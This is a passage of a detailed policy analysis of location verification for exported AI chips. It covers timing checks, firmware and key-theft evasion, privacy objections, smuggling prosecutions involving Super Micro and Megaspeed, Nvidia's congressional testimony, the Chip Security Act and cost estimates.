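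Suppose there are 6 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia sold in two years by the earlier estimate. Suppose also that 140,000 of them, CNAS's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024, are in forbidden places and never check in. The figures cover different periods, so this is only an illustration.

| Share of lawful chips that check in | Lawful chips that are silent | Chance that a silent chip is diverted |
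|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 million | 2% |
| 50% | 2.9 million | 5% |
| 90% | 590,000 | 19% |
| 99% | 59,000 | 70% |

At today's level of coverage, an investigator who chose a silent chip would be no more likely to find a smuggled one than if they had picked any chip at random. At 99% coverage, most silent chips would be worth pursuing. Smugglers behave the same way in every row, and silence becomes a better signal only because honest owners enrol.

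Nvidia can get some of this benefit without enrolling every chip in the world. If every non-US neocloud obeys its new rule, a missing chip in that group will stand out, even if millions of chips elsewhere never check in. The rule won't help with chips that smugglers divert before anyone installs them, because those look the same as lawful chips waiting in a warehouse for a building to get power. Nvidia could require a first check-in within a set time after delivery, but the limit would have to be generous.

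### Altered firmware and stolen keys

An owner could also let the chip respond but change its firmware. Attestation should then return a failure, which is more useful than no response because it identifies the chip and shows that it is switched on. A failure can have innocent causes, such as outdated firmware, but the vendor can ask the operator to reinstall the official version and try again. An honest operator should be able to do that within days.

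The H100 may not reliably block old firmware, which is a harder problem because a genuine earlier version matches measurements that the vendor once accepted. A vendor can reject versions with known bugs, but that forces updates on operators who would rather not change a working machine.

The worst case for a vendor is an owner who has extracted the chip's secret key. The owner can use the key to keep answering check-ins from the permitted country while the chip runs somewhere else, so the vendor may never see a missed check-in. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is "very small and difficult to remove". But Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design the protection around the key to withstand advanced attacks by people who physically hold the chip.

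Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler attacking the hardware would have to repeat the work for every GPU. That might be worthwhile for a government that wanted to hide a few chips without leaving a trace, but it seems a poor way to hide 10,000, since keeping them offline costs almost nothing. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be far more dangerous, because someone could exploit it on thousands of chips.

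If the vendor discovers that a key has been stolen, it can stop accepting that key. It then can't locate the real chip, just as it can't locate any other chip that doesn't respond. The vendor might discover the theft if an inspector visits and can't find the GPU that has seemed to answer every day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for screening and then have a running chip prove its identity cryptographically. An inspector who connects directly to the GPU would know that the answer wasn't coming from elsewhere.

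Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of keys. They tested this on 24 rented H200s with a program that makes parts of the chip race one another and records the order in which they finish. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, though the sample was so small that the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

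Fingerprinting is a promising way to recognise a chip, but it cannot yet locate one. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. The vendor would also have to record each chip's fingerprints before selling it, so the method would not cover the millions already sold. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

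### Is a location check a backdoor?

In 2025, Nvidia, its Chinese critics and some US commentators all treated location features as a security threat. These features are usually compared to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware that would have let officials read private communications. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what a location check must be able to do.

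The location check needs very little beyond the GPU's signature on a random number. The landmark doesn't log in, run commands or read the chip's memory, and the secret key never leaves the chip. Unlike a Clipper-style key, which could decrypt other people's messages, a signature can't decrypt anything. This is a good answer to the charge that the check is a backdoor, at least if the check works as described. It won't much reassure a customer who suspects that the chip contains something else, but the same suspicion would apply to the chip without a location check.

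The check brings some ordinary security risks. The Action Fund says that a software-based check introduces "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That is probably right, but any new program that handles messages from the internet might have software flaws that attackers could use. According to the implementation outline, firewalls normally block the incoming pings that its design needs, so operators would have to make an exception. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the server open every connection. Someone could also break into the vendor's system for distributing the software and reach every machine that runs it. Operators already accept the same danger with Nvidia's drivers, so the additional risk seems modest.

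The worry about kill switches is better founded than advocates acknowledge. The Action Fund says that the Chip Security Act forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. It doesn't ban building one. Some supporters of location checks would like to go further, and the implementation outline suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failing a check, once the system has proved accurate and secure. With a 2% false-rejection rate, this would shut down honest data centres. A timing check doesn't require the ability to slow or disable chips, but an operator has reason to ask whether that will be added later.

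Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* makes a different objection, that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities. This would be a strong argument against tracking every chip continuously, but it is less convincing against occasional checks, because the chip itself produces the signature, however many companies stand between it and the vendor.

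### Privacy and isolated data centres

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a timing check would not reveal what a customer is doing with a chip, or even exactly where the chip is. That is true of a single reply, but replies from a whole fleet would show roughly how many GPUs a company has at each site and when it switched them on, which its competitors would very much like to know. A foreign government might reasonably dislike an American company holding that information about its national data centres.

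The Action Fund replies that chip companies already collect far more invasive data about power use and temperature. That is partly true, but Nvidia gets those readings only from customers who enrol. The Fund's better argument is that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit governments' access to the data but not the vendor's.

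Cryptography could protect some of a chip owner's privacy. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a way to prove that a machine is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. A regulator could then learn only that a chip was in Malaysia. With a timing check, however, the landmark's operator would still see the reply time and an internet address, so the operator would have to be trustworthy. O'Gara and colleagues list chip owners' privacy and resistance to tampering among the problems that need more research.

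Data centres with no outside connection have the best privacy, but because their owners designed them that way, a missing reply to a location check is not evidence of where the chips are. An audit could be quite rigorous, because a GPU can sign a random number from an inspector's laptop without an internet connection, and the inspector already knows what country the building is in. The Action Fund says the bill would also accept a certificate instead of an audit if it came from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, though its reliability would depend on that company.

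## What smuggling cases show about what vendors knew

Most of the public record on AI chip smuggling consists of prosecutors' allegations, though a few defendants have pleaded guilty. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. A guilty plea proves the case only against the defendant who entered it.

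Prosecutors have to show who arranged a shipment and who lied about it. They have little reason to describe a chip maker's records, so court filings reveal much more about smugglers than about vendors. The fullest evidence of what a vendor knew concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, because two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer about it under oath.

### GPUs that never left their boxes

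In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty, while two other men had been charged but not convicted. According to prosecutors, the ring bought the GPUs by naming false end customers, took them to American warehouses, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and sent them abroad. Prosecutors publicised conventional evidence, such as payments from China, false paperwork and the changed labels, and none of it appears to have come from the chips themselves or from Nvidia.

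Location software would probably not have caught this ring, because GPUs in boxes never run it and Nvidia's new requirement does not apply to a buyer posing as an American customer. A deadline for a first check-in might have helped, since a buyer who had promised to install 500 GPUs would eventually have had to explain why none had come online. The GPUs would have been in China by then, but the seller could have refused the next order.

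*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a similar case in Florida. Prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more attempts, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

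Another case in the same article shows, if the allegations are true, that ordinary customer screening can work. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The men allegedly forged documents to make the end user look like a company in Thailand. Compliance controls at an unnamed seller stopped the order, which was slightly bigger than everything prosecutors attributed to the ring in Texas. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

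The published evidence against the three men is mostly their own messages. When one drafted a pitch to new partners, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A seller checking an order sees an end-user certificate, a website and perhaps some financial records rather than such messages. The men allegedly discussed faking all three.

Nvidia told Fortune that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. That may well be true, but the company did not say which prosecutions, or whether the useful information was a suspicious order, a serial number or a report from a machine. A suspicious order that Nvidia refused seems most likely, because a vendor learns about a new customer mainly from the customer's application to buy.

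### Dummy servers and a Japanese buyer

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026 prosecutors charged company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of its servers to China. On 8 December they added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026).

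Only Sun has pleaded guilty, doing so in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says "three rogue individuals" got around its compliance process.

Prosecutors allege that the men hid their Chinese customers behind a pass-through company. When US inspectors came to check on the servers, they allegedly found non-working replicas because the real machines had already gone to China, AFP reports in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

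A check on the chip itself would have exposed the use of dummy machines more easily than any other known smuggling method, because a dummy has no GPU to sign a challenge. Asking the operator to switch the machines on would have exposed non-working dummies without any cryptography, but a smuggler could then have tried dummies with cheap working computers inside.

The inspector also has to choose which servers to test. Random testing is very good at exposing an operator who has shipped away most of its hardware and left dummies in its place, but poor at exposing one who has shipped away only a little. If half the servers in a large fleet are dummies, the chance that 20 random tests miss all of them is about one in a million. That chance rises to 12% if a tenth of the servers are dummies, and to 82% if one in a hundred is. In that last case, the inspector would need about 300 tests to have a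 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

It is unclear how investigators first learned of the scheme. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the investigation behind the new indictment had been running for more than a year. The evidence in Inquisitr's AI-assisted summary, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), is mostly text messages between Liaw and Shao and includes no telemetry or location data from a vendor.

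The messages suggest that Super Micro's screening worked, at least at first. In late February 2025 the company put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Sun told Liaw Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. They allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, while writing that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Customer screening relies on the seller's staff wanting to know who the buyer is. If the allegation is right, Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, knew who the buyer was and helped to conceal it.

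The case also makes it harder to say what the vendor knew. If prosecutors are right, a senior person at Super Micro knew exactly where the servers were going, while its compliance department thought the company had stopped selling to the customer. Nothing in the public account suggests that Nvidia knew about the Japanese order.

### What Nvidia learned about Megaspeed, and from whom

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. The Straits Times has put its deals to supply AI computing at US$13 billion, but because these are not chip purchases, the figure does not show how many GPUs the company had. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and organised their shipment to China. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

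Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave the most detailed account of what the company knew when he answered questions under oath before the leaders of both committees on 2 December 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). The following sequence is drawn from his account and the government's.

| Date | What happened | Whose account |
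|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Commerce and Justice departments |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed | Teter |
| February 2025 | Super Micro stops doing business with Megaspeed | Super Micro |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice departments |
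| June 2025 | US agents and Singapore police visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Commerce and Justice departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Commerce and Justice departments; an Nvidia spokesperson |
| October 2025 | Nvidia's staff cannot open crates at a Malaysian site, and Teter orders a block | Teter |

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the request came in late 2024, months before Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia also knew that Commerce officials had carried out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). In these checks, officials visit a buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. The investigators'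 interest gave Nvidia good reason to look harder before its chief executive said anything so definite, although it was not evidence that Megaspeed was smuggling, and Huang may not have known about it.

In the spring or summer of 2025, a senior Nvidia executive told Teter about a meeting on a Singapore government investigation into Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed and is not related to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed had attended. People at Nvidia learned of Megaspeed's troubles from governments, colleagues and Megaspeed's lawyer, and later from newspapers and a failed site visit, but no witness has described a report from a GPU as a source.

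The government had not formally told Nvidia to stop selling. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to ship to a particular customer, or put the customer on a public blacklist, the Entity List. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had blocked Megaspeed without either. Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that this helps Huang's defence and makes things harder for the Commerce Secretary, whose department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. Senator Scott has asked the department for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

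### June or October

The date of the block matters because it shows how quickly Nvidia acted on what it had learned. The government and Nvidia's own spokesperson both gave June 2025, the month after Commerce asked for the sales records. Teter said he was "certain" of October but not of any earlier date. He also said Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting".

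Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, reports that the New York Times found Nvidia sold more than $800 million of chips to Megaspeed after adding it to the block list. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that the June listing prohibited "any further sales or shipments". Nvidia may have listed Megaspeed in June but not enforced the block until October. If there was no block before October, Nvidia kept selling for about five months after Commerce had asked for its records. In either case, Nvidia was slow to act on information it already had, and software that located GPUs would not have fixed that.

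Teter blocked Megaspeed in October because the people Nvidia sent to check its hardware in Malaysia could not open the crates. Megaspeed told them this was because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. That may have been true, but Teter said, "I wanted our people to be able to get in there and see everything." A vendor would face the same choice about whether to block a customer if a GPU stopped responding to location checks.

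Teter also said that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and that he could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. His account fairly describes what a site visit can establish, but it is weaker than Huang's assurance to the Senate.

Even a perfect count could have missed the servers in the indictment, because Nvidia's inspectors would compare Megaspeed's racks with what Nvidia knew had gone to Megaspeed. If another company had ordered servers for Megaspeed under its own name, those servers would not be on Nvidia's list, and the count would match the list without them. This may explain how Nvidia could visit the sites and believe that nothing was missing. Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. A week later, prosecutors alleged that it had helped to divert them.

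Bloomberg found further evidence in regulatory filings. According to Deutscher, it reported that the filings link Megaspeed to a data-centre campus in China that hosts smuggled Nvidia chips, some of them reportedly owned by a company that Alice Huang controls. No court has tested these findings. If they are right, a reporter could find some of the GPUs by reading filings about a data centre.

Location software would have given mixed results at Megaspeed. It could not have checked the GPUs in the crates, because they were not running. It could have confirmed that installed and enrolled GPUs were in Malaysia, but not whether someone in Beijing was renting them. It would have added most to Nvidia's visits if Megaspeed had enrolled GPUs and then moved them, because those GPUs would have stopped reporting or appeared in the wrong country. For servers that other companies ordered, it would have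 helped only if Nvidia had expected those companies to enrol them and had followed up with those that didn't.

### What Huang told the House

On 1 December 2026 Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from the leaders of the two House committees. By the end of the day he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The Republican chairmen described the same exchange when they released the transcript on 4 December, so the parties do not dispute this part of his testimony. Huang repeated the admission to the Senate on 3 December.

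Huang did not know or could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales had brought in, what checks Nvidia had done, or why it had stopped selling to the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). In the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes.

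Chairmen who want Congress to pass an export-control law use the count as a talking point, and any witness would forget a good deal over 11 hours. The list of subjects is more informative. But a chief executive may not know figures that his company has, and Nvidia must have had most of these, because Commerce had asked for its Megaspeed sales records 18 months earlier. Huang's answers show what he was willing or able to say about Nvidia's knowledge, but they are a poor guide to what was in its files.

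Huang and Teter also disagree about the block. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of all 183 pages of Teter's interview, sets out their answers side by side. When asked in the House whether anyone had brought the block to his attention, Huang said no, then clarified that he had learned of it "at some point". Teter said the next day that he had told Huang about it "right away". On 3 December, Huang told the Senate that he had heard about the block from Teter, but had learned the reason for it only after his House interview.

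Nearly all of these accounts could be true. Teter never said outright that he gave Huang the reason, and he twice cited legal privilege. The conversation was also more than a year old. Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter from Huang's messages because he routinely deletes them, according to the chairmen's index to the transcript.

Teter's description of how Nvidia handled export compliance matters more to the question of what the company knew. He oversaw the trade-compliance team but called the work "a team and companywide effort", and agreed when Meeks suggested that no single person was in charge. Under that arrangement, one department could hold the sales records, another could hear about the Singapore investigation, and a third could approve the next shipment. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly accounts while it examines possible export violations, and has told the Securities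 and Exchange Commission that senior managers "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top".

### Serial numbers and hidden trackers

A serial number can show who first bought a smuggled GPU, but only if someone reads it. Police can do so after a seizure. Nvidia may also see the number when an owner asks for help, since the company says it gives no service or support to diverted systems, and it would have to recognise them to refuse. A support request from Shenzhen for a GPU that Nvidia had sold to a customer in Malaysia could expose diversion. None of the published accounts of these cases describes such a request, and a careful smuggler would avoid making one by using an independent repair shop.

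The labels on a GPU are less reliable than the identifying numbers stored in its hardware. The ring in the $160 million case allegedly relabeled its GPUs, which could mislead a customs officer who looked only at the outside. Relabeling would not have changed the stored numbers, but reading them requires unpacking the GPU and connecting it to a computer.

Physical trackers work on boxed hardware, so they complement software that needs a running machine. A Reuters investigation revealed their use in August 2025. One source described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Smugglers had learned to look for them. Reuters also cited court papers in which one alleged smuggler warned another to check a server carefully for a tracker.

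A tracker can provide much stronger evidence than a missed check-in because it can follow a server from a warehouse in Malaysia to a building in Shenzhen. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they hide a tracker in it, and the battery will run out. They would have had no reason to put one in servers for a Japanese company that looked like an ordinary customer. It is not known whether investigators used trackers in the Super Micro or Megaspeed cases. Commerce says only that it found suspicious activity at Megaspeed through "proactive monitoring", which could mean trackers, trade records or a tip.

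### How much the cases leave out

Court cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such investigations, told Fortune that most take years to develop. The smuggling in these cases took place mainly between 2023 and 2025, and Nvidia did not make its Fleet Intelligence software generally available until May 2026, so no case tests whether the software would have stopped a smuggler. The guilty pleas establish that people diverted chips and that the customer checks of those years did not stop all of the diversion.

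The cases are also weak evidence that vendors had location data and ignored it. Prosecutors have not alleged that Nvidia did this. A filing might not mention telemetry because none existed, or because prosecutors had enough evidence from text messages.

The most useful estimate of the total number of smuggled chips is still the one from CNAS, which put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because smugglers have the best figures and don't publish them.

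The Super Micro allegations give a rough check on the lower end of the range. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's valuation, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 70,000 GPUs. The real number is probably lower, because the price of a server includes other parts and newer GPUs cost more. But if prosecutors prove their case and even a quarter of those servers went to China in 2024, that scheme alone would account for more than 10,000 chips that year, and the bottom of the range would be too low. By the same arithmetic, the $160 million ring handled 3,200 to 4,400 chips.

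## What a legal requirement would ask for and what it would cost

Whether location verification is feasible depends on what it has to achieve. Nvidia's software already reports a location for operators who install it, but nobody has a method for finding a chip that its owner keeps offline. A law has to set a standard somewhere between the two. The Chip Security Act sets a lower standard than the public debate would lead you to expect. Under the text that a House committee approved in March 2026, a company might be able to comply without timing signals to locate its chips.

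### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill applies to chips based on their export classification. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives the categories as 3A090 and 4A090, the US control list entries for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them. AMD and Intel would have to comply for any of their chips in those categories, although most of the debate has been about Nvidia.

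The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip sent to a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits and timed signals both count. Each chip would need only one mechanism, and the Commerce Department would decide which. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the passages quoted in the post are more precise than the press summaries of the bill.

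The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, such as China. This is easier than locating the chip. If an operator moves a server from Singapore to Bangkok, the mechanism only has to show that the server did not end up somewhere forbidden.

Two qualifications lower the standard further. The verification has to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted. The second qualification addresses much of the industry association's complaint about infeasible mandates, because Commerce would struggle to justify requiring a technique that did not work. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, Nvidia's software will have been on general release for seven months, so the company could hardly argue that a check on willing operators is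 infeasible. A technique not shown to work until 2028 could be required only in the bill's second stage, after Commerce has assessed stronger mechanisms.

The committee roughly doubled the deadlines in the original bill, as Rehman's comparison shows.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
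| Issue a rule on reporting | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Commerce must | Commerce may, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The duty to report seems to have become stricter between the original bill and the committee text. CSIS describes the original bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The committee text calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, once the people responsible have had a reasonable time to check or repair it. A company whose GPUs stopped responding could therefore have waited for evidence of a problem under the original wording, but would now have to report the lack of response after that time.

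This is probably the most important change in the text, because a smuggled chip is much more likely to stop responding than to report that it is in Shenzhen. It also means that BIS would hear about every honest data centre that failed a timing check, unless the operator could confirm the chips' location another way, perhaps by inviting an inspector.

The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU already running in Kuala Lumpur therefore seems to fall outside it as long as the current owner keeps it there. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028, the sale would probably count as a transfer and bring the GPU under the rule. This could help with the second-hand market, where the paper trail is weakest, but it would do nothing about chips already smuggled into China.

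As the committee wrote the permitted options, inspections are the weakest. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, so an operator could prepare for them. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, for example, besides staging dummy servers, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present against a list sent in advance.

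The committee text would allow but not require Commerce to register where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. That could become a serious gap, because BIS can't notice that a chip is missing unless it knows which chips to expect. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS's present records show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today, and that its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. BIS would not need to create new paperwork, because it already requires such logs, along with a report every six months, from data centres in its "validated end user" programme.

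### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

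Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it an attractive place to put a contested measure. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the three bills. He did so on 3 December, the same day Huang testified before his committee.

A senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water resources act and a forestry act, so members will be voting on much more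 than chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three chip bills in the text.

On 9 December 2026 the act was not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill that day, and both chambers then had to vote on it. Shepardson and Freifeld thought the House could vote that week. Negotiators often change a bill when they add it to a larger one, so the final deadlines and definitions may differ from those the committee approved in March.

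### Renting chips from abroad

A location requirement would not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department already has a rule against such rentals, and the defence bill would make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. A statute would be harder to undo than a rule because only Congress could repeal it. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" on AI exports, for example, is no longer in effect, as Tech Policy Press notes.

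Either version requires the cloud operator to know who the customer is, who owns the customer, and how much computing power it has rented. A chip maker does not have these records. Before cloud access came under the export rules, Avellar and Grunewald suggested several ways to get and check this information.

The most established measure is a stricter identity check before the sale, using software that searches corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies. They rate it moderately effective. It could reveal that a Singapore customer has a Chinese parent company, but it can't monitor what the customer does after the sale. They give the same rating to auditing how much computing capacity an operator has provided to each customer, though nobody yet uses such audits for export control. Comparing the customer's declared purpose with its line of business gets a low rating, presumably because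 a plausible business is easy to invent.

None of these records depends on where the chip is. The rules on renting and on location are still connected, because a Chinese developer who finds smuggled chips too expensive may rent chips in Malaysia instead, and one who can no longer rent has more reason to pay a smuggler. If a country enforced only one of the rules, some of the demand would probably shift to the route covered by the other.

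### What CSET concluded

The fullest independent assessment is CSET's September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timing checks and "topology" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise tells Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald rate video more highly, as moderately effective, but they also worry about its security because an operator could use AI to generate a false feed.

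CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods, inspections and timing checks, would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Timing checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

This result is strong within the model because CSET tried 10 million combinations of uncertain numbers rather than relying on one favourable set of assumptions. But the true values could lie outside the ranges it tried. A "detection" also means something different for each method. A timing check can show that a chip's location has not been proved, while an inspector can see whether there is a server in the rack. CSET still wants inspectors, mainly to follow up leads from timing checks.

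Timing checks cost less than inspections largely because their cost rises little as the number of chips grows. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 and BIS wants four a year at each of 500 data centres. That comes to $40 million a year, and it doubles if the number of data centres doubles. If 500 landmark servers cost $500 a month each, they would come to $3 million a year, and could check twice as many chips for not much more. These prices are invented, but with the same server bill, an inspection would have to cost less than $1,500 for inspections to be cheaper.

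As a condition of its support, CSET wants regulators to let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria, and to decide only after a testing period whether to require a particular one. The committee text would allow this, since it lists several mechanisms and Commerce could accept more than one. CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip is meant to be, which is harder to reconcile with an optional record.

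In its report, CSET mildly favours location verification. It finds that the method could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

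In Feldgoise's account, BIS aims to find and break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every smuggler would be impossible. It now relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies that report themselves, and checks abroad. Timing checks would add another source of leads. They could be worth having even if they missed most smuggled chips, as long as investigators had time to follow up on the leads.

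### What it would cost

The most often quoted figure is a 2024 estimate by IAPS that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also reports that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million, but it draws on research by the same institute, so this isn't an independent estimate.

The estimate of $1 million over three years seems low for a service that governments would rely on. It comes to about $330,000 a year, which would pay for one or two experienced engineers and some rented servers. That might be enough for a few dozen landmarks and a simple program. A production system would also need security reviews, support for several generations of chip, and staff on call at night to deal with failed checks. IAPS later gave a figure of 100 to 500 landmarks, which would probably also require a larger budget.

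But the estimate could be very wrong without making the system expensive for Nvidia. If the true cost were $100 million, a hundred times the estimate, and Nvidia spread it over 6 million chips, it would come to about $17 a chip. A data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, so this would add less than 0.05% to its price. A smaller chip maker would pay more per chip because it would spread the fixed costs over fewer chips, which is a good argument for chip makers sharing one set of landmarks.

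The smuggled chips are worth much more. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $36,000 to $50,000 each, those chips would be worth $16 billion to $23 billion. A $100 million system would be cheap if it prevented even 1% of that trade, but nobody knows whether it would prevent 1% or 50%. The estimate of the trade is also uncertain, because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

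The more serious expense is following up when a chip fails a check. Someone has to contact the operator, compare records, perhaps send an inspector, and sometimes build a legal case across several countries. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which they think would not fully close the gap. BIS also has to enforce controls on many goods besides AI chips.

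They would therefore give much of the work to exporters and independent auditors. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so Commerce would have to create one or do without. Using exporters is quicker, but companies would then have to look for evidence against their own customers. Software alone can't solve this problem. A cheap check that produces thousands of false alarms could leave BIS worse off than a more expensive one that produces fifty good leads.

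### Where supporters and critics disagree

Supporters of the bill include safety campaigners and conservatives. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) says of AI chips that "we have no idea where they go" and calls the bill a practical answer. The quotation exaggerates, since Nvidia knows the first delivery address of much of its hardware, but it fairly describes many chips after resale.

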